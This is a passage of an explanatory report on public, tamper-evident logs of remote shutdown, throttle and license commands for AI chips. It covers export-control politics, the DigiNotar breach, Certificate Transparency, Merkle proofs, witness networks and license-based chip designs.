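# Public, Tamper-Evident Logs of Remote Commands to AI Chips

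## What a public log of AI chip shutdowns is for

AI chips are processors built for the heavy arithmetic that modern AI systems require. The most powerful ones run in data centers, where a company may link thousands together to train a single model. Researchers and policy groups have proposed giving someone other than the owner the power to remotely stop these chips, slow them down or cancel their permission to run. Such an order is called a governance command. The authority is whoever holds the cryptographic keys that sign these commands, which might be a government department, the chip's manufacturer or an international body.

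Someone could use the power to shut down AI chips remotely to cripple rivals quietly. A public log of shutdowns is a proposed safeguard. The authority would have to enter every governance command in an append-only log, a record that anyone could read and from which it could not remove or change an entry unnoticed. The log is meant to make secret shutdowns difficult, so that owners, courts, legislatures and other governments learn of a command while they can still respond. This purpose is fairly narrow, since a log does not settle whether a shutdown was justified.

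### What the commands do to a chip

A chip that receives a disable order drops or finishes its current work and accepts no more until a later order releases it. A throttle order slows the chip, for instance by lowering its clock rate or the rate at which it exchanges data with neighboring chips. A few throttled chips can slow thousands of others, because large models are usually trained on chips that work in step, each waiting for the slowest. Owners may also mistake throttling for an ordinary fault.

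A revocation order cancels the chip's license, a signed and usually time-limited permission that the chip needs to keep working. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a design in which each chip would carry a hardened security module. This small protected component would check whether the chip's built-in software and license are up to date, and block the chip from operating if either is not. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the license periodically, much as software companies renew product keys.

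If licenses have an end date, the authority can also disable a chip by not issuing the next license. A log of commands would not record this non-renewal, because the authority never sends a command.

Suppose that 20 owners hold 1,000,000 chips and that every chip needs a new license each week. The authority then issues 1,000,000 licenses a week, or about 1.7 a second. One owner holds 40,000 chips, or 4% of the fleet. A disable order stops all 40,000 as soon as it reaches them, while throttling them to half speed removes roughly the work of 20,000 chips. If the authority instead withholds licenses, and the expiry dates are spread evenly across the week, about 5,700 chips stop each day until all have stopped on the seventh. An outsider who knew only the weekly total would see it fall from 1,000,000 to 960,000, but couldn't tell whether the authority had withheld licenses or a large batch of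 chips had been retired.

### Why advocates want remote control

Smuggling is the most immediate reason to build AI chips that can be shut down remotely. The United States bars the sale of its best AI chips to China, but the rule is hard to enforce once a chip has left the country. CNAS argued in January 2024 that export controls had to be very broad to work at all, that this breadth hurt American firms and alienated partner countries, and that smugglers were evading the controls anyway. If a chip needs a regularly renewed license to run, a smuggled one will stop working when its license runs out, wherever it is.

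There is now little doubt about the scale of the smuggling. *Action Alert* (2026), FDD Action's lobbying sheet for chip-tracking legislation, cites *Financial Times* reporting that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells, then NVIDIA's most advanced chips. The other side of the debate has since conceded that smuggling occurs. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips into China, though he maintained that the company itself had complied with the rules.

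Other advocates are concerned about dangerous training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that a government trying to stop a reckless project would find the chips easier to act on than anything else the project uses. Chips are physical objects that regulators can count and withhold, and a handful of companies dominate the key steps in making them, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share. The paper's list of possible enforcement methods includes remote enforcement through hardware and shared control by several parties over risky training runs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues differ a good deal among themselves on which of these methods would be desirable.

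Two governments that distrust each other might agree to a treaty limiting large training runs if each could check on the other. CNAS suggested that chips could let developers prove how much computation a run had used without handing over sensitive data, and that licenses could be used to penalize anyone who refused to take part. It added that only a few allied countries would have to coordinate to put these mechanisms into all cutting-edge chips, since those countries encompass the whole supply chain. This makes the plan more feasible, but it also makes the potential for abuse serious, because a switch built in at so few points could reach nearly every leading AI chip in the world.

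### What exists in December 2026

The full system of security modules and expiring licenses is still a design, but CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the necessary features in 2024. Apple uses them to keep unauthorized apps off the iPhone, Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and some commercial hardware already runs on operating licenses. Those products were not secure against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that a leading firm would need 18 months to four years to close that gap.

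NVIDIA has built a more modest tool, a monitoring service now called Fleet Intelligence. It collects readings such as power use, temperature and errors, and it cannot change how a chip runs. When NVIDIA described the software in December 2025, it was optional and customers would install it themselves. "Neoclouds" are newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA made the tool a requirement for neoclouds outside the United States, to help combat smuggling (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

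NVIDIA's tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server readings and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives over optical fiber within a millisecond must have come from within about 100 kilometers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China easily, but Malaysia from Singapore much less reliably. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

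The deployed system monitors chips but does not command them. Moving from monitoring to commanding may take only a small change. CNAS proposed that manufacturers could add an early version of the operating license to exported chips through a firmware update, with no new hardware, as a stopgap for shipments to places where diversion is likely.

NVIDIA rejects that step outright. The company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement that Export Compliance Daily (2025) covered that August. Its main argument is that a built-in switch is a single point of failure that hackers or hostile states would look for. NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a government backdoor that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and its existence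 undermined users' confidence. NVIDIA also compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. It accepts monitoring software that works with the user's knowledge and consent, which describes the 2025 version of its fleet tool better than the 2026 requirement.

NVIDIA objects partly to the secrecy of a kill switch and partly to the switch itself, and a public log mostly addresses the secrecy. If every shutdown command immediately appeared in a public record, the vendor could not use the switch secretly. But the switch would still exist, and an attacker who stole the vendor's access to it could still do damage by shutting down chips, although the log would make the shutdowns public.

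### What the Chip Security Act would do

Congress has come close to requiring chip tracking, though not shutdowns. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (May 2025) would have required companies to report credible signs that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it, and the Commerce Department to study further security mechanisms. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the tracking mandates, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that NVIDIA staff told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review*, whose questions NVIDIA did not answer.

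In July 2026 lawmakers moved to fold the bill and two other China-focused export measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last obstacle was Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who first signaled support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that the text could appear within days. As of December 4, the Act was close to passage but not yet law, and its final wording was not public.

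Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered on June 28, is the best guide to that wording. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require that every covered chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion. The term covers location pings, periodic on-site inspections, and attestations by an American company that all its chips are accounted for, so an exporter might comply without any new electronics. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, complains that the record is optional even though it would be useful later for verifying a treaty.

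The June wording of the Act neither creates a remote shutdown power nor rules one out. Under it, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing means confining a chip to a permitted area). In March, FDD Action described the corresponding clause in an earlier version as a guarantee that the required mechanisms would not affect how chips function. The June clause is weaker than that because it does not forbid Commerce from requiring a kill switch. The same list of provisos leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched, so Commerce could still demand one if another statute allowed it. The section also would not apply to chips inside the United States.

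### Shutdowns that nobody announces

Covert seizure is the secret use of governance commands to take computing power from others and gain control over them. The culprit might be a head of government, an executive at the chip maker, a faction inside the agency that holds the keys, or an intruder who has stolen them.

In the imaginary fleet, the authority could cut off the owner of the 40,000 chips and call the matter a confidential compliance problem that the owner may not discuss. The other 19 owners would notice nothing. A month later the authority could do the same to another owner, and then to a third. Each victim would know only of its own outage and have some reason to think it exceptional. After five owners of about that size, a fifth of the fleet would be shut down, and the remaining owners might by then have received private hints about how to stay in favor. This strategy depends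 mostly on secrecy, which keeps the victims from learning about each other and gives courts and legislators nothing to react to.

No such case involving AI chips is publicly known. The nearest real example involves satellite internet. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs Starlink, had told an engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage over parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake territory there. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Troops lost communications and drone surveillance, and an attempt to encircle a Russian position stalled. Reuters relied on three people familiar with the order, and SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

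If Reuters is right, the public learned of the order almost three years later. Soldiers could see that their terminals had failed, but not why. From the ground, a deliberate command looks the same as enemy jamming or a technical fault, and only SpaceX had the records to tell them apart. The episode was a covert cut-off, not a covert seizure, because nobody used it to gain control over the Ukrainian army. But it shows how few people need to know about such an order, even when it affects a closely watched war.

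### Where the idea of a log comes from

Under the proposal, the authority would have to publish each governance command in an append-only log, and outsiders would keep checking that the log was complete and unaltered. In stricter versions, the chip rejects any command that arrives without evidence of publication. If Starlink had kept such a log, a Ukrainian officer could have checked whether anyone had ordered the blackout.

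The complete design has no well-known author, and its parts come from different places. The warning about abuse appears in the literature on governing AI through chips, where Sastry and colleagues list the centralization and concentration of power among the risks of the whole approach and recommend that every control come with "substantive and procedural safeguards." That literature also discusses record-keeping, but mostly as a way for authorities to monitor chip owners. The verification that CNAS describes lets a chip's user prove to an outsider what the chip has computed, and the record in the Huizenga amendment would show Commerce where exported chips are and who has them. A log of commands would instead let chip owners and the public see what the authority does.

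The technique comes from web security, where browsers already rely on public append-only logs to catch certificates issued for a website without its owner's knowledge. The cryptography has therefore been used heavily for years, but it is untried for chip shutdowns.

### Hashes and signatures

The log's technical design relies almost entirely on two tools. The first is a hash function, which takes data of any length and computes a short string of fixed length, called the hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in a thousand-page document gives a hash that looks nothing like the old one. Different documents with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible documents than hashes, but finding such a pair by trial would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts,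 a number with 39 digits. In practice, someone who has kept only the 64 characters can therefore tell years later whether a document is still the original.

A hash also conceals its input if the input is hard to guess. Nobody can run the function backwards, but if an authority published only the hash of "disable all chips of owner 7", a reader could hash the same sentence for each of the 20 owners and find the match. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the sentence before hashing it.

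A digital signature shows who approved a message. The authority generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. To sign an order *m*, it computes the hash H(*m*) and combines that with the private key to produce the signature *s*. Anyone with the public key can run a test on *m* and *s* that succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that order. A chip maker can build the public key into the chip, which then tests each order it receives and ignores any that fail. The signed text also needs a date or serial number, or an eavesdropper could record a genuine shutdown order and send it again a year later.

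A chip can use a signature to check that an order is authentic, but not to find out who else has seen the order. An authority could sign a shutdown order, send it to 40,000 chips and erase its own copy, and every chip would correctly accept the order as genuine.

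## How an append-only log exposes tampering

An authority could keep its own record of every shutdown, but anyone who controls its computers could edit that record. This happened in 2011 to a Dutch company whose signatures much of the internet relied on, and the response led to the tools for public logs.

### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar sold certificates for websites. A certificate is a signed file stating that a public key belongs to a particular site, and a browser checks it before opening an encrypted connection. Every browser has a list of certificate authorities it trusts. In 2011, any authority on the list could issue a certificate for almost any website, and the site's owner might never find out.

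*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the attack for the Dutch government. An intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on June 17, 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on July 1 and produced the first rogue certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It had missed one for google.com, which somebody posted publicly on August 28. By then attackers had been using it for weeks to pose as Google, and the investigators counted 298,140 IP addresses among the victims, 95% of them in Iran. In *Operation Black Tulip*, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, faults DigiNotar, which went bankrupt after the attack, for not telling its customers or the government at once.

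The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not say whether that was all of them. DigiNotar's logging software ran on servers that the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering in the log files. A suspicious entry was therefore some evidence of misuse, but a clean log could not rule it out. The investigators also found serial numbers that matched no certificate in the company's official records. Since nobody could tell the good certificates from the bad, the system's rules required software makers to stop trusting DigiNotar's issuing servers.

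An authority that can disable chips would be in much the same position, except that the person misusing the keys might also be in charge of the records.

### Certificate Transparency

A team led by Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes the original design, usually called RFC 6962 after its number in the internet's main series of technical documents. An issuer sends each new certificate to several logs, which other organizations may run, and each log operator returns a signed receipt. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that browsers now generally reject certificates without these receipts. Anyone can read the entries, so Google can look for google.com certificates that it never ordered. Under this system, browsers would have rejected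 the DigiNotar intruder's certificate unless it had been logged, and Google could have seen it in the logs.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, later revised the design. It formally replaces the 2013 version, RFC 6962, but is still experimental. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, which sets the conditions for logs that Chrome recognizes, accepts only RFC 6962 and a newer "static" format. All three designs use the same kind of hash tree. Laurie and colleagues point out that such a log could hold any sort of data, as long as some rule limits what gets in. For governance commands, the rule could be that the authority must have signed each one.

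### Building the tree

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, hashes a log's entries in pairs so that a chip owner can check one entry without downloading and hashing all the others. Hashing the whole file and giving the result to as many people as possible would be the simplest way to protect the log, but checking one entry would then require the whole file.

Suppose the log holds eight governance commands. The operator first hashes each entry, so h1 = H(entry 1), h2 = H(entry 2) and so on. It then joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), where ‖ means "followed by". Two more rounds of pairing and hashing leave a single hash, called the root.

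```
                     root
                /            \
           h1234              h5678
          /     \            /     \
       h12       h34      h56       h78
      /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
     h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
     |    |    |    |   |    |    |    |
     1    2    3    4   5    6    7    8     entries
```

Before hashing, the operator puts a zero byte in front of each entry and a one byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch holds as many entries as the largest power of two smaller than the total. A log of six entries therefore has four on the left and two on the right. The number of entries alone determines the tree's shape, so the operator cannot rearrange it.

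The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called the signed tree head, summarizes all the log's entries at that moment. With a common signature scheme it is little more than 100 bytes, and anyone who saves it can later detect a change to any entry it covers.

### Checking that one entry is in the log

Say that entry 6 is an order throttling the chips of owner 7, and that the owner wants to confirm its presence in the log. The owner has the text of the order and the signed tree head for eight entries. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which consists here of three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The owner then works up the tree:

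1. h6 = H(entry 6)
2. h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6)
3. h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
4. root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result equals the root in the tree head, entry 6 is in the log. The owner can check this without seeing the other seven entries. To fake such a proof for an order missing from the tree, the operator would have to make a different text lead to the same root. That would require finding two inputs with the same hash, which nobody can do in practice.

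### Checking that nobody has changed an old entry

A monitor is a party that reads the entries and looks for suspicious ones. Suppose a monitor saved the tree head when the log had six entries, and now sees a new tree head for eight. The operator sends a consistency proof consisting of h1234, h56 and h78. From these the monitor calculates both roots:

- old root = H(h1234 ‖ h56)
- new root = H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78))

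If both results match the signed tree heads, the first six entries are identical in the two versions, because the same h1234 and h56 went into both roots. The length of the proof depends on how many entries the old log had. Going from four entries to eight takes one hash, h5678, because the old root was h1234. Going from seven to eight takes four hashes, the maximum for a log of eight.

Suppose that entry 3 recorded an order to disable 40,000 chips, and the authority persuades the operator to change the number to 400. The new text changes h3, and therefore h34, h1234 and the root, but not the other 11 hashes. The operator can sign the new root, but the monitor still has the tree head for six entries and asks for a consistency proof. If the operator supplies the new h1234, the monitor can't reproduce the old root, and if it supplies the original h1234, the monitor can't reproduce the new one.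 The proof would also fail if the operator deleted entry 3 or inserted a backdated order.

The monitor then holds two tree heads, both signed by the operator, that cannot belong to the same append-only log. The operator can't plausibly deny signing them unless it claims that somebody stole its key. This is the main improvement on DigiNotar's records, which the intruder could edit without contradicting anything that outsiders held.

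The method works only if somebody kept an earlier tree head. If nobody looked at the log between the original order and the alteration, the operator can rewrite entry 3 without being detected. The failed proof also doesn't show what the old entry was. To prove that entry 3 once read 40,000, a monitor needs its own copy of the original text and the hashes that connect it to the old root. A serious monitor would therefore download every entry as it appears, recalculate the root, and keep both the entries and the roots.

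### A log for a million chips

Each time the log doubles in size, an inclusion proof grows by one 32-byte hash. In the example fleet of 1,000,000 chips and 20 owners, the authority might log every weekly license separately or make one entry per owner per week.

| What the authority logs | Entries in 1 year | Longest inclusion proof | Entries in 10 years | Longest inclusion proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
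| One entry per chip per week | 52,000,000 | 26 hashes, 832 bytes | 520,000,000 | 29 hashes, 928 bytes |
| One entry per owner per week | 1,040 | 11 hashes, 352 bytes | 10,400 | 14 hashes, 448 bytes |

An inclusion proof in the log of 52 million entries takes up to 26 hashes because 52 million lies between 2<sup>25</sup>, about 34 million, and 2<sup>26</sup>, about 67 million. The log with one entry per owner takes up to eleven because it has slightly more than 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, entries. A consistency proof can take one hash more than the longest inclusion proof. Even with the signatures on the tree head, the proof for a single chip's license would be smaller than a short email, so proof size is a poor reason to log less.

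Storage used to be a stronger objection to public logs. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues most of the web's certificates, was paying almost $1 million a year in cloud costs for its RFC 6962 logs. Each six months of entries filled a database of 7 to 10 terabytes, and readers who tried to download everything sometimes overloaded these databases. The fleet's log would be much smaller, at 52 gigabytes for a year of individual licenses, even with a generous 1,000 bytes per entry.

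The static format has since removed most of the expense. An operator stores the tree as ordinary files called tiles, each holding up to 256 hashes or entries, and readers assemble the proofs themselves from a handful of these files. The operator's server no longer has to calculate an answer to each request, and anyone can copy the whole log cheaply. McPherrin estimates that running one such log on a single server costs about $10,000 a year. Let's Encrypt stopped running the older type and now has only static logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. The cost of a log would be negligible for the owner of a fleet worth billions of dollars, and a university or a newspaper could afford to keep a full copy.

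### Showing different people different logs

Inclusion and consistency proofs do not prevent a split view, in which different readers receive different versions of the log. Suppose the log has 1,000 entries and the authority wants to shut down owner 7 in secret. The operator prepares two versions of entry 1,001. Owner 7's chips receive a tree that contains the shutdown order, while everyone else receives a tree with a routine license in the same position. Both trees have valid signatures, and each passes every inclusion and consistency test when a reader checks it alone.

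Laurie and colleagues acknowledge the problem and conclude that, without some further defense, users have to trust the log operator. The deception is hard to maintain, though, because the trees differ at entry 1,001. No later version of one can be consistent with the other, so the operator must keep the two audiences apart for as long as the log exists. If owner 7 and an outsider compared tree heads even once, they would discover the deception. But an owner that is under pressure or has lost its connection to the outside world may not be able to make that comparison.

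Independent parties called witnesses make this comparison routinely. Each witness keeps the last tree head it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two and adds its signature to the new tree head only if the proof is valid. Chips and owners can then ignore any tree head with too few witness signatures.

Suppose a chip requires signatures from three of five witnesses. Two conflicting views would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both. A witness that follows the rules would never do this, because no valid consistency proof connects the two views. This assumes that all chips and outside readers rely on the same five witnesses. If owner 7's chips had a different list, the operator could get three signatures for each view without any witness breaking the rules.

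If a chip requires signatures from three of five witnesses, the operator needs to corrupt only one to create a split view. The operator could show one view to two honest witnesses, show the other view to two more, and bribe the fifth to sign both, giving each view three signatures. The bribed witness's signatures would be proof of its misconduct, but only to someone who saw both views. In general, if a chip requires *k* signatures out of *n*, a split view needs at least 2*k* − *n* corrupt witnesses.

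| Signatures required, out of five | Corrupt witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline without halting the log |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

For shutdown orders, requiring four of five witnesses probably adds a lot of security for a small loss in reliability, since an outage among the witnesses only delays a shutdown. But if each new license also had to pass the witnesses, an outage of two of them could stop renewals and eventually the chips, so each witness would gain some power over the fleet.

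A witness doesn't read the entries. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware (devices' built-in software), where a witness could not tell whether the firmware was legitimate. A witness's signature also doesn't show that the entries are available. An operator could get a witness to countersign a tree head and then refuse to release the newly logged order. Monitors would see the number of entries rise but be unable to download the new one, which Laurie and colleagues would treat as misbehavior if it went on for long.

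### Which witnesses exist

Witness networks are running, but most are still in testing. The one that transparency.dev describes consists of 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, held by trusted custodians. A single Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all 15, and transparency.dev wants more independent organizations to join. A chip maker should therefore be wary of counting them as 15 separate witnesses.

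In April 2026 Google listed one witness for development and another for staging, the final round of testing before real use, and was still preparing its production service. In *Certificate Transparency*, IPng Networks offers a staging witness and a testing witness that it supports until December 2029. Geomys, a software firm, runs another staging witness and warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that it "has decent odds of encountering bugs".

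Sigsum, a free system for logging signatures, lets users adopt a ready-made list of logs and witnesses (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). The first list for production use has two logs and three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. All three companies are Swedish, so Swedish courts have jurisdiction over them all. That may be acceptable for software signatures, but it would be a serious weakness in a log meant to constrain governments.

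### The promise to log later

Adding an entry to a large tree used to take time, and issuers did not want to wait. RFC 6962 therefore lets a log operator respond immediately with a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay, which is 24 hours by convention. Browsers normally check this promise rather than an inclusion proof.

A certificate can stay out of public view for up to twice the merge delay, because the operator may take 24 hours to add it and then keep serving a tree head up to 24 hours old. Aas reports that several important logs missed even the 24-hour deadline. An operator could also break the promise deliberately. The security company Hardenize points out that an issuer and two log operators could together produce a certificate with valid timestamps that never becomes public, and that a government might compel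 them to do so if all three were in the same country.

A two-day delay is unpleasant but tolerable for certificates, because a rogue certificate does harm for as long as attackers can use it, which in DigiNotar's case was weeks, and the issuer can revoke it once somebody finds it. A shutdown does much of its harm immediately. If the authority disabled owner 7's 40,000 chips and the order took 48 hours to appear in the log, the owner would lose 1.92 million chip-hours before any outsider could read about it. Someone planning a covert seizure could disable the chips of five owners that size in one afternoon while the public log still showed nothing unusual. By the time the entries appeared, the victims might no longer be able to respond.

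The delay is no longer necessary. Valsorda (2024), in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, introduced software for static logs that collects new entries for a second, adds them to the tree and then returns a timestamp. The wait is about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most, which any lawful shutdown could probably tolerate. Chrome limits the merge delay of static logs to one minute, which DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, justified by the need to detect certificates quickly. This limit reduces the worst case from two days to two minutes.

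A timestamp from a fast log is still a promise, and a dishonest operator can break a one-minute promise as easily as a 24-hour one. Demanding the inclusion proof itself is stronger. Chrome is moving that way with Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the issuer signs one tree head for up to millions of certificates and each certificate is little more than a proof of inclusion. The main motive is to save space, because signatures that resist quantum computers are large. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes trials with the internet company Cloudflare, a first public phase in early 2027 and admission of further issuers in the third quarter of that year. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), the proposed standard, was still a draft in July.

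Google writes that under this system nobody can issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. The mathematics guarantees that the certificate is in a tree, but the tree is public only if other parties hold copies, so Google plans for outside organizations to mirror the trees and countersign them. The stricter kind of command log, in which chips reject unpublished orders, could use the same rule.

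### Blockchains and software logs

A blockchain also uses hashes to make old entries hard to change, and Bitcoin arranges the payments in each block as a Merkle tree. But Bitcoin also has to stop people from spending the same coin twice. No central party decides which payment came first, so thousands of computers have to agree on the order. Governance commands come from one authority, which can number them itself, so a log with one operator and a few witnesses is enough. Such a log is also much faster, since Bitcoin adds a block only about every ten minutes. However, no single government can easily stop or rewrite a large blockchain. An authority's log could get part of this benefit if somebody copied its tree heads into a blockchain every hour, which would in effect make the blockchain one more witness.

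Logs of software releases are a closer comparison. The checksum database for the programming language Go records a hash of each published version of a code package, so developers who download the same version can confirm that they received the same code. The static format for certificate logs borrows directly from this database. Sigstore keeps a public log of software signatures, so a project's maintainers can notice releases that someone else has signed in its name.

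Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service that runs AI requests from iPhones on Apple's servers, is probably the best precedent for a log of chip commands. Apple logs a hash of each software version that the servers may run, and the phone sends its data only to a server that can prove it is running a logged version. The phone therefore enforces publication without anyone having to read the log. Apple also has a commercial reason to publish, because the log makes customers more willing to trust the service. An authority planning a covert seizure has a reason not to publish. Logged software is easier to check than a logged shutdown, because researchers can examine the software themselves, while the justification for a shutdown may rest on evidence that they never see.

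### What the mathematics cannot show

An inclusion proof shows that a text was in the tree that the operator signed, but the text may still be false. An entry could report that the authority disabled 400 chips when it disabled 40,000, or give smuggling as the reason when the real reason was which politician the owner supported, and the hashes would still be valid. The time on a tree head is also only the operator's claim, although a witness that adds its own time can show that the entry existed by then.

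A valid proof also doesn't show whether the order was lawful. The DigiNotar intruder issued certificates with the company's genuine keys, and a thief with the authority's keys could submit commands that look exactly like official ones. Laurie and colleagues say that their logs do not detect bad certificates and that website owners have to look for them. Website owners know which certificates they ordered, whereas the owner of disabled chips knows that they have stopped but may have no way to judge whether the authority had good grounds.

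Completeness matters most for detecting covert seizure, but the tree can't show whether commands are missing from the log. If the authority sends 1,041 commands and logs 1,040, the tree of 1,040 entries passes every test. Logs of web certificates had the same gap for years. Until June 2026, DigiCert, a large issuer, let some customers keep their public certificates out of the logs, for example to hide the name of an unannounced product. Browsers warned visitors when they met an unlogged certificate, which gave most issuers a strong reason to log everything. A chip would need to make a similar check before obeying a command, though this would not catch non-renewal.

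## What to record, and how chips can refuse unpublished commands

A log of commands would miss the non-renewal of a license, so the authority has to log more than its commands. How much more depends on how the licenses work. The researcher James Petrie has published two detailed designs for them.

### Licenses delivered by firmware update

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) works out the details of the firmware-based license that CNAS had outlined, an approach known as offline licensing. Each license is a small signed file that specifies one chip, a license number, and a quantity of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

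The chip looks for a license whenever it starts up or exhausts the previous one:

1. It searches its memory for a license that carries its own ID and a higher number than any license it has used before.
2. It checks the regulator's signature against a public key stored in the firmware.
3. If the license is valid, the chip permanently records the license number and adds the permitted cycles to a meter. If it finds no valid license, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
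4. It reduces the meter as it works. At zero it halts and returns to step 1.

The record of used licenses must be stored in memory that the owner can't rewrite, or the owner could reuse one license forever. Petrie suggests one-way fuses inside the chip, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, and weekly licenses for five years would use up 260. A chip with too few fuses would need longer licenses, which would make the off-switch slower but give the owner more time to protest when a renewal doesn't arrive.

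Owners could also save up licenses instead of using them. Petrie treats this as an attack, because the saved licenses would keep chips running after a regulator stopped approvals, and suggests that regulators demand proof of use before issuing more. The saved licenses would also be a useful defense for an owner facing a covert seizure.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

A firmware lock has a few weak points that a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip could target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each new chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as some of the chip's addition or data routing, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly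 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, a leading AI chip of 2022.

A security block starts with a usage allowance of zero each time the power comes on. It generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number used only once, which the owner forwards to the authority. The authority signs and returns a license for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit, adds the amount stated in the license to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off its part of the chip.

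Each license is valid for only one random number, so nobody can reuse it or stockpile licenses in advance. A chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance. After a blackout, every chip in the building needs new licenses before it can work. Someone who could cause a brief power failure and then delay the licenses could therefore stop the whole data center at once.

Petrie calls this arrangement a dead-man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. An ordinary off-switch works only if a signal reaches the chip, and no signal can reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. Smuggled chips are the most likely to be kept this way.

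### Disabling a rival by sending nothing

A dead-man's switch is also suited to a covert seizure, since the authority only has to withhold licenses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a similar danger between states, involving AI chips with a guarantee processor, a tamper-protected component that enforces rules several governments have agreed on. The processor locks the chip if those governments do not regularly renew its software. A government that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign the next renewal.

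### Logging every request and renewal

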